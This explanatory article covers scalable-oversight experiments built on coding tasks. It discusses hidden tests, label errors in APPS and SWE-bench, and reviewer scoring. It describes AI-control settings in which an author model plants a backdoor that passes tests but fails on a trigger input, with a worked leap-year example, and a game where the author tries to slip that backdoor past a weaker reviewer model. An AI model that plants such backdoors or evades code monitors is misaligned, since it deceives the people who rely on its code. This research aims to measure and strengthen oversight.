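# Code with hidden tests and planted backdoors as a test of oversight

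## How code gives an overseer's judgment a known answer

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. A programmer faces a small version of it whenever they decide whether to use a program written by a language model, since the model may know more than they do about the algorithm or its edge cases. Researchers have proposed aids for the supervisor, such as debates between two models or a second model that criticises the first one's work. To find out whether an aid helps, they have to count how often the supervisor makes the right decision, so they need to know what the right decision was.

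*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks for which they need scalable oversight, so they also struggle to verify that an oversight method works. If a reviewer approves a program and no one can tell whether the program is correct, the approval is not evidence of how reliable the reviewer is.

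With computer code, an experimenter can have a reliable answer that the reviewer lacks. An author model writes a program, and a reviewer, who may be a person or another model, accepts or rejects it. The experimenter keeps the ground truth, a record of whether the program is right or wrong, and scores the reviewer against it. This record can come from hidden tests, which neither the author model nor the reviewer can see, or from a planted fault, an error that someone put into the code on purpose.

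### Sandwiching

The general design is older than its use with code. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) took up sandwiching, an idea Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is already more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model. They may question, prompt or train it however they like, but they may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written.

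The experts come in only after the non-experts are satisfied. They compare the model's behavior with that of a model they have supervised themselves. Bowman and colleagues call this the inner loop. In an outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the inner loop until they can say whether methods of that kind are good enough and how often they fail. The aim is a method that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt without an expert's help, since everyone will be in that position once models surpass the experts too. Cotra's example was whether a group of people without medical training can get a model to give only sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

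Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, some from specialised exams and some about long stories that participants had too little time to read. On the exam questions, participants working alone averaged 57% correct. The model alone reached 66% with the best prompting method, and participants who could chat with the model reached 75%, compared with a published estimate of 90% for experts. When the participants' pooled vote on an exam question reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time. Without an answer key, the researchers could not have distinguished these confident mistakes from correct answers.

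The experiment also required supervisors who did worse than the model when unaided, as every later study of this kind must. One participant in each group of five beat the model unaided (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories). Bowman and colleagues excluded both from the results because testing people who already know the answers doesn't show whether someone can supervise a model more capable than they are. They acknowledged that the exclusion creates a selection effect.

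*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends sandwiching to software. The non-expert is a user who may not know enough about software development to check the model's output, and the paper measures success by how close that user's supervision comes to an expert's.

### Tests in the expert's place

Experts are expensive, and they would have to read every program. Bowman and colleagues had already dropped experts from their own experiment, in what they called a relaxation of the design. When a task comes with a dataset of known answers, researchers can score the outcome against those answers without an expert, because the expert's knowledge was recorded beforehand.

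For code, the written-down knowledge consists of tests. The simplest test is an input paired with the output a correct program must give. A computer runs the program on the input and compares its output with the correct one, so nobody has to understand the program. Tests are also more flexible than an answer key for multiple-choice questions, a format that Bowman and colleagues listed among the limits of their own study because it is unrealistically unambiguous. A programming problem has an unlimited number of correct solutions, and the same tests can score any of them, including ones no one has thought of before.

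Hidden tests can provide the known answer only while they stay secret. A reviewer who could run them would not need to judge the code, and an author model that could see them might write code that passes them but fails on other inputs. Most tasks therefore also include a few visible tests, which the author model and usually the reviewer can read or run.

Bowman and colleagues note that a fixed set of labels, used in place of an expert, doesn't show the best result that expert supervision could have achieved, so an experimenter can compare a reviewer with perfection but not with a good human specialist. Labels can also be mistaken, since a program may pass every hidden test and still be wrong.

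### Where the tasks come from

Many of the tasks come from two collections that researchers built to measure how well models write code, not to test reviewers.

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduces APPS, a set of 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete, such as Codeforces and Kattis. Each problem describes what a program must do, in about 290 words on average. The easiest involve tasks like counting the vowels in a string, and the hardest are at the level of national and international programming contests. APPS contains 131,777 test cases in all, and the 5,000 problems set aside for evaluation have about 21 each. Under the paper's "strict accuracy" measure, a solution counts only if it passes every test case for its problem.

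Contest problems usually print a few sample inputs and outputs in their text, so their tests are already split into visible and hidden ones. *CodeJudge-Eval* (2024), which used APPS to test models as judges of code, notes that each problem has at least one test case that does not appear in the text. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) found that some problems print only two samples, one or none, whereas earlier researchers had assumed three.

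Hendrycks and colleagues also gave an example that shows why such programs make good material for reviewers. They asked GPT-2, a small early model, for a program that counts pairs of sorted arrays under certain conditions. The model wrote a tidy program that prepares factorials, defines a function for binomial coefficients and prints the product of two such coefficients. The program passes none of the tests, although it looks like the work of someone who knows the subject.

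APPS programs are short and self-contained, whereas *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from real software projects. On the code-hosting site GitHub, users report bugs and request features in posts called issues, and developers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that had been accepted, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests, which narrowed the set to 2,294 tasks.

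Running the tests produces the ground truth. For each task, Jimenez and colleagues restored the project to its state just before the fix, added the developers' new tests and ran them. They then applied the developers' fix and ran the tests again. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second, called fail-to-pass tests, check the behaviour that the issue asked for. Tests that passed both times, called pass-to-pass tests, check behaviour that a fix must leave intact. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose tests call a function introduced by the fix, since nobody could guess its name from the issue.

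The author model receives the issue and the whole codebase, typically around 400,000 lines, and returns a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. The patch counts as correct only if every test in both groups passes, so a patch that fixes the reported bug but breaks something else is wrong. The author model does not see the fail-to-pass tests, which arrive with the developers' fix. Some pass-to-pass tests are not strictly hidden, because they may already be in the project's files, where the author model can run them.

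*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists some of the method's many successors, including SWE-bench Verified, designed to have more reliable tasks, and SWE-bench Pro, designed to have longer and harder ones.

### One trial from start to finish

A single trial has seven parts: a task, an author model, the code it writes, the material the reviewer sees, a verdict, a label and a score. These parts can differ greatly between studies. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), students of computer science and electronic engineering reviewed APPS programs. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), six language models reviewed patches for SWE-bench tasks.

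| Part of the trial | Wen and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | An APPS problem | A GitHub issue from SWE-bench |
| Author model | A small code model, before and after further training by reward | Mainly GPT-5.4, working as a coding agent |
| Code | A short Python program | A patch to a large project |
| What the reviewer sees | The problem and the program, for ten minutes, with the means to write and run tests of their own | The issue, with material such as the patch, the agent's summary or a record of its work |
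| Verdict | Confidence that the program is right, in five steps from 0% to 100%; anything above 50% counts as acceptance | Accept, reject or uncertain, by majority of five votes |
| Label | Right if all the problem's unit tests pass | Right if the official fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass |
| Score | Among other measures, how often reviewers accept a wrong program | How often the reviewer rejects defective patches, and how often acceptable ones |

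The verdict and the label must be produced separately. Guo and colleagues remove any changes the author model made to the tests before running the official ones, so that the model cannot influence its own label. They also keep the names and contents of the official tests from the reviewer. (In one diagnostic condition, they show the reviewer the overall result of the official tests to learn what it could achieve with a decisive check.) The experimenter compares the verdict with the label only at the end. There are four possible outcomes: a wrong program is rejected (a catch) or accepted (a miss), and a correct program is accepted (the right decision) or rejected (a false alarm).

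Experimenters vary what the reviewer sees more freely than any other part of the trial, and this choice changes what the trial measures. A student who can run the program for ten minutes is doing a different task from a model that reads a patch once, so results from one set-up are weak evidence about the other.

### A wrong function and a backdoored one

A small invented example shows what each source of ground truth provides. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns True for leap years. In the Gregorian calendar a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 count only if they are divisible by 400 as well. The author model writes:

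```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function passes both visible tests, returning False for 2023 and True for 2024. A hidden test checks 1900, which was not a leap year. The function returns True, so it fails the test and the experimenter labels the program wrong. This is a natural error, since nobody planted it and the author model left out the century rule. To catch it, a reviewer who has the task, the function and the two passed tests must either remember the rule or think of trying a century year. The label depends on which year the hidden test checks. Because 2000 was a leap year, the function would have passed a hidden test of that year and been labeled "right".

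For the planted version, the experimenter starts from a correct function and adds two lines:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year == 2150:
        return True
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

This function gives the right answer for 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000, but the wrong one for 2150. A planted fault like this is called a backdoor. The code still passes its tests but gives a wrong result on a chosen input, called the trigger.

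With the natural error, the experimenter knows that the function is wrong and has one year that proves it. The failed test does not identify the faulty line, which is a serious problem in a project of 400,000 lines, though not in a one-line function. It also does not show how many other inputs fail (1800 and 2100 do as well). With the backdoor, the experimenter knows which lines cause the error, which year triggers it, and that the function handles every other year correctly.

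The backdoored function passes all the hidden tests, so they cannot supply its label. The label comes from the record that a backdoor was planted, and the experimenter can confirm it by running the function on the trigger input. AI control experiments in 2023–24, which studied how to use models that may be untrustworthy, introduced backdoored APPS solutions as a setting. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) adopted this setting and counts a backdoor as valid only if the altered program passes the problem's original tests and gives a wrong output on the input named as its trigger.

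An experimenter who knows where the fault is can check a reviewer's reasons as well as the verdict. A reviewer might reject the first leap-year function because it does not handle negative numbers, and this would count as catching the fault if only the verdict were compared with the label. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) evaluates the explanations that models give with their yes-or-no verdicts, and also uses pairs of correct and buggy programs. Planting a fault automatically produces such a pair. The functions with and without the two extra lines are otherwise identical, so a reviewer who treats them differently is responding to the fault.

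A planted fault need not be a backdoor. Guo and colleagues note that experimenters can't control what is missing in real omissions, so they made 34 test cases, each by deleting one necessary piece, such as a branch of the logic, from an official fix. However, these faults are limited to ones an experimenter thought of, and the errors that models make unprompted may look different.

### Scoring the reviewer

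Over many trials the four combinations of verdict and label add up to two rates:

- catch rate = wrong programs that the reviewer rejects ÷ all wrong programs
- false alarm rate = correct programs that the reviewer rejects ÷ all correct programs

A reviewer's skill shows only in the gap between the catch rate and the false alarm rate. As Guo and colleagues observe, a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. A reviewer who accepts everything never raises a false alarm. Someone who rejects three in ten programs at random will catch about 30% of the faulty ones and reject about 30% of the sound ones, which leaves no gap between the two rates.

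How much a given gap is worth depends on how common faults are. Take 1,000 programs of which 50 are faulty, and a reviewer with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The reviewer flags 135 programs, of which 40 are faulty. The other 95, about seven in ten, are false alarms, because the reviewer flags 80% of the 50 faulty programs and 10% of the 950 sound ones. If half of the 1,000 programs had been faulty, the same reviewer would have flagged 450, and 400 of those flags would have been right. Experimenters often use a much higher share of faulty programs than a working programmer would meet, so the share of correct flags in an experiment can overstate how reliable the reviewer's flags would be in practice. The rates at which the reviewer flags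 faulty and sound programs do not depend on the mix, provided the faults are of the same kind.

The total number of flags follows from a formula that *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a study of imperfect automatic judges, uses to correct for their mistakes. In the terms used here:

share flagged = false alarm rate + (catch rate − false alarm rate) × share faulty

With the numbers above, that is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.135. An experimenter who has measured both rates on labelled programs can also count the flags in an unlabelled batch and solve the formula for the share of faulty programs. This requires dividing by the difference between the two rates, so the estimate is too unstable to be useful when they are close together.

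Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for the two rates. The reviewer in the table is right 895 times in 1,000, but a reviewer who accepted every program without reading it would be right 950 times despite catching nothing.

The catch rate and the false alarm rate also tend to move together when an experimenter changes the procedure. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) has a model read the same program several times and counts the program as flagged if any reading reports a defect. Extra readings can only add flags, on both faulty and sound programs, so the study always reports the two rates together. Its test set contains 110 defective programs that had all passed their visible tests. Its catch rate therefore covers only the faults left after the easy ones were removed, and is not comparable with a rate over everything a model gets wrong.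 Test sets of this size also leave room for chance error. For example, a catch rate of 80% measured on 50 faulty programs could easily be off by ten points either way.

Studies use different terms for these rates, which can mislead anyone comparing results. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* calls the catch rate recall and counts a correct program that the auditor flags as a false positive. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for the opposite error, a wrong program that the reviewer accepts. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* does the same, so its false negative rate is the false alarm rate defined above. Guo and colleagues use the terms "catch" and "over-rejection". They also let the reviewer answer "uncertain" and keep those cases in the denominator, so a faulty patch that the reviewer does not catch was not necessarily accepted.

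Some reviewers give a degree of suspicion instead of a yes or no. The experimenter then has to choose a threshold above which a program is rejected. A lower threshold catches more faulty programs but also rejects more sound ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance without a chosen threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked faulty program gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly picked sound one, with ties counting half. Suppose two faulty programs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The faulty program scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every faulty program above every sound one gives 1.

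AUROC is convenient for comparing reviewers, but it does not depend on how rare faults are, so it can make a reviewer look better than they would be in practice. If the reviewer in the table gives only yes-or-no verdicts, their AUROC is 0.85, even though seven in ten of their flags are false.

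## How reliable hidden tests are as ground truth

A test suite can mislabel a program in two ways. If the tests are too weak, a wrong program passes them and is labeled correct, as the one-line leap-year function would have been if the hidden test had been 2000. If the tests are too strict, a correct program fails because a test requires something the task never mentioned, such as an exact error message. In both cases, the experimenter counts a reviewer's correct verdict as a mistake and an incorrect one as a success.

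### The effect on a reviewer's score

The size of the distortion is easy to work out if the reviewer's verdicts depend only on whether the code is really right or wrong. Let c be the reviewer's true catch rate and f the true false alarm rate. Suppose that a share e of the programs labelled correct are in fact wrong. The reviewer rejects those at the rate c and the others at the rate f, so:

measured false alarm rate = (1 − e) × f + e × c

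With c = 0.8, f = 0.1 and e = 0.2, this comes to 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24. The reviewer appears to reject 24% of correct programs when it actually rejects 10%, and two thirds of the apparent false alarms are programs with real faults.

Strict tests have the opposite effect. If a share u of the programs labelled wrong are in fact correct, then:

measured catch rate = (1 − u) × c + u × f

With u = 0.3 and the same reviewer, this is 0.56 + 0.03 = 0.59, so a reviewer who catches 80% of faulty programs appears to catch 59%. Subtracting one formula from the other shows what happens to the gap between the two rates:

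measured gap = (1 − e − u) × (c − f)

In the example, label errors halve the gap from 0.70 to 0.35. Even a perfect reviewer would score a catch rate of only 70% and a false alarm rate of 20% against these labels. Two reviewers scored on the same labels would keep their order, but the difference between them would also halve, so the experimenter would need a larger sample to detect it.

The assumption behind the formulas is often too simple, because wrong programs that pass a test suite probably have subtler faults than those that fail it, and a reviewer will tend to catch fewer of them. Suppose 100 programs are correctly labelled wrong, and the reviewer catches 80. Another 100 are labelled "correct", but 20 of these are wrong, and the reviewer catches only 8 of the 20. The measured catch rate is 80%, while the true rate is 88 out of 120, or 73%. Weak tests can therefore make a reviewer seem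 both better at finding faults and more prone to false alarms than they are. The measured catch rate is especially likely to be too high for a reviewer who runs their own tests, because those tests may miss the same inputs as the hidden ones.

### Wrong programs that pass on contest problems

A widely repeated figure for the APPS problems is that 60% of the programs that pass the tests are wrong. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives it as background without describing a measurement. It probably comes from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, which reports the same percentage. The AlphaCode researchers picked 50 APPS problems where a model with a billion parameters had passed the tests at least once in 10,000 attempts. They read one passing program for each problem and judged 60% of them to be wrong, or 70% counting those that were correct but too slow.

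So the 60% represents about 30 programs, and sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from roughly 46% to 72%. The programs also came from a small model with 10,000 attempts at a problem, which gave it many opportunities to pass weak tests by luck, so the figure can't be used to predict the result of one attempt by a much better model. It does show that the number of tests is a poor guide to their quality, since APPS averages about 21 tests per problem. The AlphaCode researchers note that some problems have far fewer tests than the average and that several tests may check much the same thing.

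They got a better result on their own collection of contest problems, CodeContests. With about 12 tests per problem, 62% of the passing programs they read were wrong. They then generated more inputs by altering existing ones, which brought the average to about 204 tests, and removed problems that still had too few. The share of wrong programs fell to 4%. Many of the remaining passing programs were too slow, however, and the wrong and slow ones together came to 46%. (*HARDTESTGEN* repeats this last figure as if it counted slow programs only.)

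Catching slow programs requires tests designed to expose them. An example from He and colleagues is adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program that walks each path separately is fast enough on random trees, which tend to be shallow. It is far too slow on a tree that is a single long chain, which a random generator will almost never produce.

To measure how often tests give the wrong label, He and colleagues took 1,253 problems from two contest sites, Codeforces and AtCoder, and had three models write ten programs for each. They got the true verdicts from the contests' own tests, either by running them or by submitting the programs to the site. They also used human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems. They compared the true verdicts with the results from three substitute test sets: their own, HardTests, and those of CodeContests and TACO, another public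 collection. The table gives the share of passing programs that were wrong, which is e in the formulas above, averaged over four levels of difficulty.

| Author of the programs | TACO tests | CodeContests tests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 39% | 48% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 30% | 38% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 15% | 7% |
| Human contestants | 19% | 22% | 21% |

The share of passing programs that are wrong depends on which model wrote them as well as on the tests. GPT-4o writes correct programs more often than the small Qwen model, so a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong on the same tests. Problem difficulty makes an even larger difference. Among the small model's programs that passed the TACO tests, 4% were wrong on the easiest problems and 82% on the hardest. An experimenter therefore can't apply a single error rate for a dataset to every author model.

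He and colleagues also found that the TACO tests rejected 21% to 25% of the models' correct programs, compared with 4% to 8% for HardTests. They count a program as correct only if it also runs within the time limit, and 30% of the models' wrong programs were wrong because they exceeded it. If an experimenter uses labels like these without telling the reviewer about the limit, the reviewer may correctly judge that a program gives the right outputs and still be marked wrong.

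### Wrong patches that pass in software projects

Patches to software projects can't be submitted to a contest site for a second verdict, so auditors of SWE-bench compare each patch with the developers' official fix. The three audits below concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that professional programmers had already screened for fairness.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three coding agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the official fix changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks another part of the project. The researchers first ran all of each project's tests and found that 7.8% of the patches had broken something. To rule out tests that fail at random, they had run the relevant tests 20 times with the official fix. They also ignored tests that only check coding style.

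They then gave a language model both the agent's patch and the official fix, and asked it for tests that pass with one and fail with the other. It found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. One of these patches was for a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, which wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with a certain setting turned off. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. This removed the false error but also allowed points that do have imaginary coordinates, which the official fix still rejects.

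A difference in behaviour is not always a fault, because the two versions may differ only on inputs that nobody should supply. Wang and colleagues read 77 of the differing patches. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. If the certain errors are typical, about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. Counting every undecided patch as wrong would raise this to about 30%. Most of that range comes from tasks whose descriptions do not specify what a correct patch must do, so reading the patches more carefully might not narrow it much.

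In *UTBoost*, a separate audit, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests and looked for cases where the official fix and an agent's patch gave different results. Two of the researchers checked each case by hand. They found 26 tasks with inadequate tests, and on those tasks 92 of the 584 passing patches were wrong. In one task, a plotting library had to handle missing data in either of two inputs, but the original test only covered data missing from both.

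Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found wrong labels that weren't caused by weak tests. SWE-bench uses a short program for each project to read test results from a log, and some of these programs misread the log. One mistook a line of description, "Regression for #9362", for a test name. Repairing the programs exposed 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passing, nearly as many as the new tests exposed.

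The largest audit came from a team with the same lead researcher. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents against stronger tests, which rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that covered the main case but missed an edge case.

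The UTBoost tests had rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. The estimated share of wrong patches therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly the auditor looks for faults, and a low estimate from an audit that isn't thorough is weak evidence that the labels are good. The worked example uses e = 0.2, which is close to the SWE-ABS estimate.

Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues repeated the exercise on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent solved 45.89% of tasks under the original tests. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

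### How researchers make stronger tests

SWE-ABS builds its tests in two stages. In the first, a language model reads the issue, the official fix and the developers' tests, and writes more tests. It then generalizes any new tests that are tied too closely to the official fix, such as those that check the exact text of an error message. Next, a program traces which lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests don't run some of those lines, the model writes more tests that do.

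A test can run a line without checking that its result is right, so the second stage uses mutants, which are deliberately altered versions of the official fix. The model writes mutants that still pass the original tests. Three models then vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the official fix. The model writes a new test to reject any mutant that behaves differently but passes, and loosens any test that rejects a mutant that behaves the same. The initial tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering the unexecuted lines raised this to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251.

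HardTests applies a similar idea to contest problems. A model describes several flawed programs, such as one that tries every possibility or mishandles an edge case, and then writes code that generates inputs on which those programs should fail or run out of time. This works better than asking the model to write all the inputs directly, because it can't reliably write out a valid input with 100,000 numbers but can write a short program that does.

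All the SWE-ABS tests depend on the official fix. The model has the fix when it writes the tests, the fix has to pass them, and the voters compare each mutant with the fix. The tests therefore measure whether a patch behaves like the official fix, which is not quite the same as whether it does what the issue requires. A patch may fail because it avoids a mistake in the official fix, or because it leaves out something the fix does beyond what the issue requires.

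One of the paper's own examples shows how hard this line is to draw. An issue in Django, a framework for building websites, called for a change in how the software passes a database password to another program. The official fix converts the password to text first. The agents wrote 25 patches that left out this conversion. All 25 passed the original test, which used a text password, but failed the stronger test, which uses passwords that are not text, such as whole numbers. The conversion makes the code safer, but the summary of the issue by Yu, Cao and colleagues doesn't mention such passwords, so a reviewer who accepted one of these patches may have read the issue correctly.

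The researchers tried to limit this problem by inspecting the new tests for all 500 tasks. They found and corrected 53 tasks where the tests required details specific to the official fix. Leaving those tasks out altogether lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2%. Some errors remained after this inspection. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked 90 labels for Django patches and changed eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong.

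### Correct patches that fail

The clearest evidence about strict tests comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. The later audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

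They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and enforced one particular way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for functions that the description did not mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

One narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for Pylint to use type hints when it draws diagrams. The developers' solution happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests start. OpenAI's example of a wide test comes from SymPy, where one official fix dealt with three separate issues. The tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

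The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model kept failing, where strict tests are most likely to turn up. It amounts to 82 tasks, about 16% of the full set, and OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks. It is also a share of tasks, whereas u is a share of the failing programs and changes with the author model even when the tests stay the same.

Suppose that a tenth of 500 tasks have tests that fail every correct patch, and that the other tests are perfect. If an author model writes correct patches for 200 tasks, 20 of them will fail along with the 300 wrong patches, so u, the share of failed patches that are actually correct, is 20/320, or 6%. If a stronger author model writes correct patches for 450 tasks, 45 of them will fail along with only 50 wrong patches, and u rises to 47%. As author models improve, a larger share of their failures comes from faulty tests. This is a serious problem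 for research on scalable oversight, which needs author models stronger than the reviewer.

Some author models have also memorized official fixes. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce an official fix, or exact details of one, for at least some tasks. In one Django task, passing the tests requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't specified in the task description. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. A patch written with such knowledge can pass a narrow test that an equally good patch written without it would fail, so two correct patches can get opposite labels.

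OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after the audit and recommended SWE-bench Pro. The research group Epoch AI now marks the test set as "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It uses only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it could validate on its own computers. Differences in the operating system or Python version can also make a test fail for reasons unrelated to the patch.

### What experimenters can do about it

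People who recheck the labels can still miss many flaws. Three experts had approved each of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in which OpenAI later found flaws. People also can't settle a label when the task is ambiguous, as with the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues left undecided. Tests check only behaviour, but a project's maintainers may also reject a patch because it is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the code. An experimenter who has labels rechecked must therefore decide which of these standards applies and tell the reviewers.

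The experimenter should recheck every label, or a random sample. Shen and colleagues warn against rechecking only the cases where the reviewer and the label disagree, because the corrections can then only help the reviewer. In the first worked example, 20 of 100 programs labelled correct were wrong, and a reviewer with a catch rate of 80% would reject 16 of them. Rechecking the disagreements would turn those 16 into catches. The four that the reviewer wrongly accepted agree with their labels, so the recheck would miss them and they would still count as good decisions.

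For contest problems, He and colleagues use an input validator, a small program that checks whether each test input obeys the rules of the problem. If the rules forbid repeats in a list of numbers, the validator rejects any input that has them, since a correct program may fail on it. (An experimenter who plants a backdoor needs the same check for the trigger.) But a language model writes the validator and may leave out rules that would take too long to verify. A validator also cannot show which valid inputs are missing from the tests.

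The expected outputs can be wrong too. Comparing several reference solutions helps catch this. For HardTests, He and colleagues ran up to eight human-written programs and accepted the outputs when two of them agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. The AlphaCode researchers were stricter and required 30 correct solutions to give the same output for each new input. Agreement doesn't help if the solutions share a mistake, and a simple comparison of outputs fails when a problem has several right answers. About a quarter of the problems in HardTests need a special function to decide whether two different outputs are both acceptable.

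A software issue usually has just one official fix, so this method is rarely available for SWE-bench tasks. Guo and colleagues instead write tests from the issue without looking at the fix, to help reviewers. They keep a test only if it fails on the unpatched project because the requested behaviour is missing, which rules out tests that would pass whatever the patch did. On 121 patches by GPT-5.4, a review procedure that combined these tests with automatic error checks and a model reviewer caught 76% of the defective patches but also rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. Most of the false alarms were in cases the automatic checks had left unresolved. Tests made this way are more independent than the SWE-ABS tests, but they leave too many cases unresolved to replace the official tests as a source of labels.

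An experimenter can also accept that some labels are wrong and correct the scores instead, by checking a random sample of programs with each label by hand to estimate e and u, then solving the two formulas for c and f. With e = 0.2 and u = 0.3, measured rates of 0.59 and 0.24 correct to 0.8 and 0.1. The estimates have to be precise, though. If e is estimated from a sample of 50 programs, the estimate could easily be as low as 0.09 or as high as 0.31, and the corrected gap between the two rates could then be anything from 0.57 to 0.90. The correction also assumes that a reviewer catches mislabelled faults as often as any others, which is doubtful because they have already escaped a set of tests.

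## Weaker models judging programs with planted backdoors

Planted backdoors come with known labels, so researchers can easily collect thousands of faulty programs. They have used these programs to measure how well a model can review a stronger model's work. The labels can still be misleading, mostly for reasons other than weak tests.

### The Backdoor Code game

Engels and colleagues turned this kind of review into a game, so that they could see how the outcome changes as the author model or the reviewer becomes more capable. The author model receives a competition-level APPS problem along with a correct solution, and has to alter the solution. It wins if the altered program meets three conditions:

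1. It passes the problem's original tests, which the author model can't see.
2. It gives a wrong output on a trigger that the author model names.
3. The reviewer does not flag it as having a backdoor.

The reviewer wins in every other case. The author model gets up to five attempts to meet the first two conditions and loses the problem if all five fail. If an attempt succeeds, the reviewer reads the program without its comments and gives five independent verdicts, and the majority verdict counts.

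The experiment used 225 problems and 14 models. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, which gives 196 win rates. The weakest model was Llama 3.2 3B, and the strongest was the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offered at the time. Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, so the models are now well over a year old.

A table of 196 numbers is hard to read, so they summarized it with Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Each model gets one score as an author and another as a reviewer, and the difference between two scores predicts who will win:

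chance that the reviewer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((author's score − reviewer's score) / 400))

If the scores are equal, the exponent is 0 and the reviewer wins half the time. If the reviewer is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and the chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. A reviewer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points ahead wins 91%. Engels and colleagues chose the scores that best reproduce the observed win rates. Only differences between scores matter, since adding 100 points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

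### From general skill to skill at the game

To learn how oversight changes with capability, Engels and colleagues also measured each model's general skill, using its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. These are Elo scores too, but they come from a different contest, so a 400-point gap on Chatbot Arena is not the same as a 400-point gap in the game. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the votes are an imperfect measure, partly because they may reflect what people like as well as what models can do.

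They then assumed that game skill depends on general skill in three stages. Below some level of general skill, g₁, a model can't play the game properly, and small improvements make no difference. Between g₁ and a higher level, g₂, its game score rises in a straight line. Above g₂ the model already plays as well as anyone can, and the line is flat again:

- game score = lowest score, if general score ≤ g₁
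- game score = lowest score + slope × (general score − g₁), between g₁ and g₂
- game score = highest score, if general score ≥ g₂

Engels and colleagues first tried the idea on a simple counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Skill has a clear upper limit because a player who knows the right strategy can't improve further, and the results showed all three stages. Other games may not show both flat parts within the range of models tested. For each game, the researchers therefore used a statistical criterion that rewards a close fit but penalizes every extra parameter, and they kept a flat part only if the better fit outweighed the penalty.

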